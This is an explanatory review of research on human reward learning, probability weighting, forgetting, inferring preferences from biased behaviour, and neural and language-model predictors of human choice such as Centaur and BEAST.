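Learning rates differed more between tasks than between people in the same task. This makes some sense, because updating quickly helps when the good box keeps changing. It also means that a learning rate of 0.77 in one task doesn't make people fast learners in general, since the same people had a rate of 0.07 in the memory task.

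People who learned faster than others in one task did not reliably do so in the next. After allowing for age, learning rates after a reward in the butterfly task weakly predicted those in the other two tasks, but the box and memory tasks did not predict each other. Learning rates after no reward had a slight negative relationship between tasks, and forgetting in one task did not predict forgetting in the other. The amount of noise in people's choices carried over best, but not between the box and memory tasks.

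Poor parameter recovery might have produced the same result, so Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who kept the same parameters in all three tasks. The fits to the simulated data showed this consistency, but the real people were clearly less consistent for most parameters and pairs of tasks.

The comparison of forgetting rates is less conclusive than it looks, however, because the parameter applies to the learned values in the butterfly task but to a separate model of working memory in the memory task. The two parameters share a name but may represent different processes, so a modeller who wants to use a forgetting rate in a new task should fit it again there.

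### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter can often separate the biases better by changing the task than by improving the statistics. The failure after five successes separated Ida from Max because a high learning rate makes an estimate drop sharply, and Prelec's curve does little to hide a drop that large.

A researcher can isolate decay by asking about the same option again after a pause with no new outcomes. Only decay predicts a different answer, because displacement requires a new outcome and a fixed weighting curve gives the same answer if the estimate hasn't changed. She can isolate spillover by asking about an untried option just before and just after an outcome for a different option. The weighting curve is easiest to see with printed odds, because people have nothing to learn or forget, though the curve may differ for learned odds.

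*Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018) reports an experiment in which directing people's attention towards either gains or losses changed the fitted loss-aversion parameter. People who paid less attention to probabilities had more strongly curved weighting functions, although this is only a correlation. A modeller might mistake the loss-aversion parameter or the curvature for a fixed attitude to risk when it partly reflects what people attend to.

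A well-chosen test can also rule out a bias that fits the data. In *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* (Rouault, Drugowitsch and Koechlin, 2019), 22 people chose repeatedly between two slot machines. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they occasionally swapped roles. Before each choice, the screen showed how many euros each machine would pay on a win. A model with distorted probabilities reproduced people's choices and fitted better than the same model without distortion. The distortion lowered low probabilities and raised high ones, as Ceren's fitted exponents do.

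The model multiplies each prize by its weighted probability, so it predicts that a player's beliefs about the machines will affect her choices more when the stakes are higher. Suppose she gives the two machines weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values money linearly. If both offer €2, the better machine is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 more to her. If both offer €8, it is worth 4.8 more. Rouault and colleagues tested this prediction. Simulations of the fitted model showed the effect very strongly, but the participants didn't show it at all.

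A model with no weighting curve matched their choices better. It adds a person's belief about which machine is better to each machine's share of the total money on offer. When both machines offer the same amount, each share is one half, so beliefs matter equally whether that amount is €2 or €8. The S-shaped curve had fitted well because it approximated this addition. The result comes from one task with 22 people, but it is a good reason to run the same kind of test before interpreting an exponent above 1 as a distortion of probability.

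### A distorted chance or a strong desire

In the laboratory, researchers usually assume that people want money and try to identify their mistakes. Outside the laboratory, researchers may know neither people's goals nor their mistakes. In machine learning, working out goals from behaviour is called reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose a woman pays $5 for a raffle ticket with a 1% chance of winning a signed guitar. An observer who assumes she weights the chance correctly will conclude that the guitar is worth at least $500 to her. If she instead follows Prelec's curve with an exponent of 0.65, she gives the 1% chance a weight of 6.7%, and the ticket is worth buying if she values the guitar at $75. A shopping assistant that inferred $500 might buy her the guitar for $400, even though she would much rather keep the money.

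Noise can also hide the strength of a desire. Suppose one person values two options at 0.6 and 0.5 and has an inverse temperature of 10, while another values them at 6 and 5 and has an inverse temperature of 1. Under softmax, both are equally likely to choose the higher-valued option. Katahira and Toyama note that a parameter for sensitivity to reward affects choices in the same way as the inverse temperature. An observer who sees only choices therefore can't tell whether a person cares more about the options or chooses more consistently.

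Offering the guitar for sure solves the first problem only if the woman makes sound decisions about ordinary purchases. If she does, and she refuses to pay $400 for it, the observer can conclude that it isn't worth $400 to her and that she overweights the 1% chance. Otherwise, she might want the guitar badly but refuse because she has an irrational reluctance to pay for anything outright.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

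Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this worry into a general result. They model a person as a reward function, which scores how much she wants each outcome, and a planner, which maps any reward function to behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and biases, including any weighting curve, and an observer sees only the behaviour it produces.

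Any reward function at all is compatible with what the observer sees, because some planner will turn it into exactly that behaviour. Three explanations fit every possible person:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do precisely what she does, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and always picks the worst action by her own standards.

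More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the explanations still predict the same behaviour. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguity about a rational person's goals, which an observer can reduce by watching her in different settings. It also puts a helper at risk, because whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible one.

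A sensible observer might reject these explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward function and a planner.

1. Take the simplest pair that matches the person's behaviour. Running its planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to describe the behaviour itself.
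2. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into any of the three silly explanations. Each is therefore almost as short as the simplest pair.
3. A sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. The behaviour doesn't contain this information, so the sensible explanation is probably longer.

Step 3 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, even in Allais's problems, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

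A further result doesn't need step 3. If we reverse the sign of every reward in a sensible explanation, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts, the behaviour stays the same. But in the new explanation, the woman hates guitars and pursues what she hates. The two reversals add very little to the program's length, and a planner that looks for the worst action is about as short as one that looks for the best, so simplicity gives no clear reason to prefer either explanation.

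When several explanations predict the same behaviour, a modeller who only wants to forecast a person's choices can use whichever is most convenient. The difference between them matters to someone who wants to correct the person's mistakes or act on her behalf.

### Assumptions that make goals recoverable

People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone, and call these "normative assumptions". Research on reward inference is in effect a search for assumptions strong enough to yield an answer and accurate enough for that answer to be correct.

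Experiments on judgement routinely use such assumptions. For example, paying the drone players by Brier score rewards honesty only if they want more money. Asking people what they believe also adds information. If the raffle buyer says her chance is 1% and the observer believes she is sincere, he can rule out that she overestimates her chance, but not that she overweights it or loves the guitar.

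The most common assumption in reward inference is that people are rational apart from random slips. This assumption fails when errors are systematic, because an observer interprets a repeated mistake as a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated them together with people's preferences. Their method works only for biases that the modeller has thought to include.

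Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to learn how simulated people turned goals into plans. To rule out implausible explanations, they either started the network close to rational planning or first trained it on tasks with known goals. Learning the biases could give better results than assuming the wrong ones. However, the network planned less exactly than a conventional algorithm, which lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

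Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan also used simulated people in *Human irrationality* (2021). They found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than not learning from her behaviour at all. But an observer with the right model of her bias could learn more about her goals than about those of a perfectly rational person. This is because her errors can depend on how much she wants something, even where a rational person might act the same way for a wide range of goals.

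No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can affect the goals inferred from it. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Dragan (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the model of behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goals. They also found conditions under which the error in the goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so that improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

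In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Minae Kwon and colleagues gave robots a model of people based on cumulative prospect theory. The model predicted people's risky choices better than one with only random slips, and robots using it worked with people more safely and efficiently. This is evidence that the theory helps with prediction, which a robot can do without separating goals from biases. That separation is necessary in the 2026 work, which infers people's preferences between robot actions. If its weighting curve is wrong, part of the error will end up in the inferred preferences, as it did in the price of the guitar.

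## What flexible neural models reveal about hand-built bias parameters

A modeller who adds a decay rate or a weighting curve to a learning rule usually compares the resulting model with other hand-built models. The best of these models may still miss much of what is predictable in people's behaviour. In the drone game, for instance, the best model was typically off by more than 25 percentage points, and nobody knows how much of that error was noise.

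We can test whether a hand-built model leaves out something systematic by training a neural network on the same behaviour. A neural network is a formula with so many adjustable numbers that it can fit almost any pattern. If it predicts new people's behaviour much better than the hand-built model does, the hand-built model is missing something systematic. If the two do equally well, most of the remaining error is probably noise, though a better network or more data might still find a pattern in it.

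The network's score doesn't show what the hand-built model is missing, so researchers replace one part of the model at a time with a network and check which replacement improves the predictions. Joshua Peterson and colleagues did this for choices between gambles in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021).

### Five models of the same choices

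In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues extended the method to learning. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points, in blocks of 150 choices. Each option's rewards drifted independently. They trained every model on data from 80% of the people and tested it on 86 others, who had faced different rewards.

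The best of 48 hand-built model variants combines the delta rule with softmax, a decay of values towards their starting point, a fixed offset and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. Four other models relax its assumptions to different degrees.

| Model | What can affect the value of the chosen option | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-built model | Its last reward and old value, by the delta rule | 60.6% |
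| Same structure with networks | Its last reward and old value, by any rule | 60.8% |
| Context model | Also the values of the other three options | 65.4% |
| Memory model | Its last reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything in the history of choices and rewards | 68.3% |

A recurrent network carries a set of internal numbers from one trial to the next, so it can store whatever features of the past help it predict.

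Eckstein and colleagues' score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices people made, although they describe it as the percentage of choices predicted correctly. For example, a model that gives two actual choices probabilities of 90% and 40% scores 60%. Random guessing scores 25%. On the log scale used for fitting, the hand-built model achieves 88% of the recurrent network's improvement over guessing. The remaining gap compounds with each choice, so over 150 choices at these average scores, the network gives the whole sequence a probability about 60 million times higher than the hand-built model does.

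### Why the second score matters

The second model could have learned any rule that computes a new value from the old value and the latest reward, including rules that take larger steps after bad outcomes than after good ones, or smaller steps near the ends of the scale. It could also have learned most curves that a modeller might apply when reading out the value, because a network can store the value with the curve already applied. Yet it scored only 0.2 points more than the hand-built model, a difference that could be due to chance, and the rule it learned was close to the linear delta rule.

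In this task, a modeller who keeps one number per option has little to gain from making the model's functions more curved. The improvement came from giving the model more information about the past. This result isn't evidence against probability weighting, because the options gave amounts of points and nobody had to judge a probability.

The memory model also keeps some hand-built assumptions: the values of unchosen options decay exponentially, the same rule applies to all four options, and the effects of rewards and past choices add together. Removing these restrictions didn't improve the predictions. The results therefore give no reason to replace the decay rule, but they do count against the delta rule's gradual averaging.

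### What the memory contains

In the memory model, the latest reward from an option sets that option's value directly, without using a prediction error or the old value. Earlier rewards matter only through the memory, which changes how much a given reward is worth. To examine the memory, Eckstein and colleagues fed the trained network chosen sequences of rewards and recorded its responses.

The model's most important component acts as a sensitivity to reward. When it is high, a small difference in points produces a large difference in value. It rises slightly after large rewards and falls slightly after small ones. It also predicted how quickly people responded, although the training data contained no response times. Some other components track only the last few rewards, while others track the whole history and could provide a baseline for how rewarding the task has been. An unusual run of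 rewards could affect how the model responds to a new reward for several dozen trials.

A single learning rate can't represent this, because it makes all past rewards fade at one speed. The delta rule also gets the effect of trends wrong. Suppose one option pays 40 points and then 60, while another pays 80 and then 60. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the delta rule values the first at 52.5 and the second at 62.5. But people were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had just risen, as if they expected the rise to continue.

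When the models made their own choices, the hand-built model and its network version showed the wrong preference, while the context and memory models showed the right one. The memory model also came closest to people's habits of repeating one option many times and then trying all four in turn. People tried all four in turn an average of 5.4 times per block, compared with 4.6 for the memory model and 2.7 for the network version of the delta rule.

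Richer memory may not explain the whole gap, for two reasons. First, each model used one set of parameters for everybody, but a recurrent network can infer individual differences from a participant's early choices and adjust its predictions, which the hand-built model can't do. Further analyses by Eckstein and colleagues indicate that this doesn't explain their main results, though they accept that it may contribute. Second, they paid participants by the hour with no bonus for points, so some of the repeating and cycling may reflect a wish to finish the task with little effort.

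### A curved rule for stated probabilities

LaFollette et al. reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the learning rule itself is curved. They asked people to inspect 100 phones from a factory, one at a time, and to state after each the chance that the next would work. The true chance drifted during the task. They analysed data from 455 people in the first study and 177 in the second.

The researchers then used an algorithm from physics that takes a list of candidate terms and keeps the few that best predict the data. The list included everything needed to rebuild the delta rule. The algorithm instead chose

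change in V = a·r − b·V²

where V is the stated chance and r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a broken one. The estimates were a = 0.11 and b = 0.24 in the first study, and 0.10 and 0.17 in the second. This rule explained 20% of the variance in both studies, compared with 14% and 17% for the delta rule.

Suppose the true chance is fixed at p. In the long run the changes must average zero, so a·p equals b times the average of V². If we ignore the fluctuations in V, the estimate settles near

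V = √(a·p/b)

With the first study's values, a person would estimate 21% when the true chance is 10%, 48% when it is 50%, and 64% when it is 90%. Her estimate would never settle above 68%, even if every phone worked.

She overestimates low probabilities and underestimates high ones, much like someone with an ordinary weighting curve. But her estimates aren't subproportional, because they are proportional to the square root of p and power functions don't have that property.

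It also links the distortion to forgetting. If an earlier outcome raised V slightly, a fraction 1 − 2bV of that increase remains after the next update. With b = 0.24, old outcomes lose 5% of their remaining influence per phone when the estimate is 10%, and 31% when it is 65%. A modeller who fitted a learning rate and a separate weighting exponent to this person would get two numbers for one process.

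The most striking evidence for the rule comes from people whose estimates were above the level where they would settle under it. After seeing a working phone, they lowered their estimates by an average of 17 percentage points in the first study and 8.5 in the second. The delta rule never lowers an estimate after a success. But ordinary noise could produce some of this drop, since someone who accidentally sets a slider too high will probably set it lower next time. The slider also started at 50% on every trial, which may have drawn answers towards the middle. And the true chance was always between 10% and 90%, so avoiding extreme answers was partly sensible.

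The exact form of the curve is uncertain too. When LaFollette et al. let the power of V vary between people, it averaged about 1.5 instead of 2. They suggest testing the rule with a long series in which every phone works, to see whether people's estimates stop short of 100%.

Their reanalysis of published data shows that the choice of rule can change a study's conclusions even when the study isn't about the rule. In one experiment by Wouter Kool and colleagues, people could either plan ahead or repeat choices that had been rewarded before. A model with the delta rule showed no effect of stakes on how much people planned, but with the curved rule, the same data implied that they planned less when the stakes were higher.

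### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that the plain delta rule misses something systematic, but they disagree about what it is. The disagreement is stronger than it first appears because the second model in the bandit study could have learned the curved rule but didn't.

Differences between the tasks may explain this. People in the phone study stated a probability between 0 and 100%, so the ends of the scale limited their answers, while people in the bandit study chose among options that earned them points. The hand-built bandit model also had an offset and a decay towards a starting value, so it could already represent some pull towards the middle.

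The curve may also stand in for memory of earlier outcomes. The algorithm in the phone study could use only the current estimate, the latest outcome and the trial number, so it couldn't have found a rule that depended on earlier outcomes. Training the memory model on the phone data would help settle the question. If that model predicted no better than the curved rule, the case for the curve would be much stronger.

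### Theory and machine learning for gambles

The best evidence on choices between gambles comes from competitions to predict them. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition with 270 problems, including 14 well-known anomalies such as the Allais paradox. Competitors had to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 problems whose results were still secret.

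The winning entry combined machine learning with a psychological model called BEAST, and its predictions were as accurate as the average choice of about 24 people. An entry based on BEAST without machine learning came second, matching the average of 23 people. The only entry that used no behavioural theory matched the average of 15 and came 16th out of 20. On the problems most like those prospect theory was built for, with stated odds and no feedback, BEAST alone matched the average of 15 people, and cumulative prospect theory with random error matched the average of 7. No prospect-theory model reached the top ten in an earlier competition either, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). However, BEAST had an advantage, because it had already predicted choices well on problems of the same kind.

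BEAST scores an option by its expected value plus the average of a few imagined outcomes, with some noise (*How Many Mechanisms?*, 2026). It has no weighting curve, but some of the imagined outcomes are biased. One bias favours the option with the better worst outcome, and another treats all outcomes as equally likely.

These two biases are enough to push people in the directions that Kahneman and Tversky found. The worst outcome of a sure 3,000 is 3,000, while the worst outcome of an 80% chance of 4,000 is zero. The gamble would also average only 2,000 if its outcomes were equally likely, so both biases favour the sure money. Once the chances fall to 25% and 20%, both options have a worst outcome of zero, and treating outcomes as equally likely gives averages of 1,500 and 2,000, which favours the riskier option. But neither bias's effect changes when the chances fall from 50% and 25% to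 10% and 5%. A model can therefore produce the common-ratio effect by treating sure amounts differently, without subproportional weighting across the probability scale.

The published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), concludes that theory helps even when data are plentiful. Plonsky and colleagues report that their combined model outperforms deep learning on large datasets and carries over to new experimental settings. In the 2019 results, the combined model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with those of BEAST alone, so machine learning mostly made small corrections to a theory that people can read.

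### One model for 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues used a much more flexible model. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 to predict those choices. They call the resulting model Centaur.

Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than specialised models did in all but one of the experiments where a specialised model was available for comparison. Its average score on the geometric-mean scale used above is 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also still predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as the use of three slot machines when the most similar training task had two.

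In this comparison, each specialised model again has one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur receives a person's whole history of choices. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur without that history on a large set of gambles, having it predict each choice separately. Without the history, Centaur did about as well as the specialised model and reached only about half of the predictability they had estimated. Much of its lead on gambles therefore seems to come from adapting to the person or the sequence, and the result is little evidence that Centaur contains a better weighting curve.

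Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person, as Palminteri and colleagues showed with a model that only repeats choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur make its own choices in the same kind of task, where the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one. Centaur adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. The comparison was with a simulated delta-rule learner rather than with people, but a person who never reacted to the swap would be unusual. In a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but didn't show this effect when it made its own choices. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in that task, based on total rewards and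 a fitted exploration parameter. Namazova and colleagues instead compared how often the better machine was chosen at each point, so a model can apparently pass one check and fail the other.

### Prediction and explanation

Critics also doubt that Centaur would explain much even if it behaved exactly like a person. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a 2025 commentary, objects that the model has no human limits on how it works and that simple changes to an experiment make it behave wildly implausibly.

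In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows memories of events to become more available as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict data showing this. Its success in predicting people who forget is therefore weak evidence about forgetting. Data in which old outcomes gained influence would contradict a hand-built decay rate between 0 and 1, but not Centaur.

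Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add an experimental objection. They gave other language models a description of a two-stage decision task without training them on it, and some fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. If models trained so differently can fit equally well, a good fit can't show that any of them works the way people do.

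One reply is that prediction is useful without explanation. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold. They also say that a reliable simulated participant would be valuable for planning experiments, but they don't think Centaur is reliable enough yet.

Binz and colleagues give a stronger reply by using the opaque model to improve a readable one. In their example, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of known reliability.

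1. A language model read the data and suggested a strategy: choose the product with more positive ratings, and let the most reliable expert break ties. This fitted better than the strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.
2. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the suggested strategy did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert.
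3. They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new model fitted as well as Centaur, and anyone can read its formula.

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes later work by Binz and his co-authors that repeats such refinements until a readable model approaches Centaur's accuracy. This work answers the objection that the approach can't lead to explanations. The readable model could still be wrong, since Ida and Max could fit the same data equally well with different parameters.

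### Which of the three biases these models reproduce

Forgetting has the best support. In people, the influence of past rewards declined slowly and unevenly over the previous 20 trials. The memory model reproduced this pattern when it generated its own choices, but the simpler models did not. Because trials followed each other at a steady pace, the test doesn't show whether memories decayed with time or were displaced by new outcomes.

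The bandit study couldn't test spillover between similar options, because the four payoffs drifted independently. In the memory model, a reward from one option can affect how the model values the next reward from another, but it does so by changing the standard of comparison, not by crediting the second option with the first one's success. Centaur's training data include a task in which neighbouring options pay similar amounts, and Centaur predicted people's choices in that task better than a specialised model did. The task wasn't among the three in which Binz and colleagues let Centaur act alone, so we don't know whether Centaur would generalise from a success as people do.

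BEAST has passed the most relevant test for probability weighting. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) reports that it captures all 14 anomalies from the competitions, and it does this without a weighting function. Centaur's training data contain many gambles, but its three solo tests included none of the common-ratio problems. It would take little effort to run Centaur on pairs of problems whose chances shrink by the same factor, with and without a sure amount.

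None of these studies used a task in which all three biases could appear together, as they could in the drone game. Training a recurrent network on the data from that game would show how much of the players' judgement is predictable, but 43 players are probably too few. Eckstein and colleagues trained their network on data from 690 people, and its advantage over the hand-built model grew as they added data.
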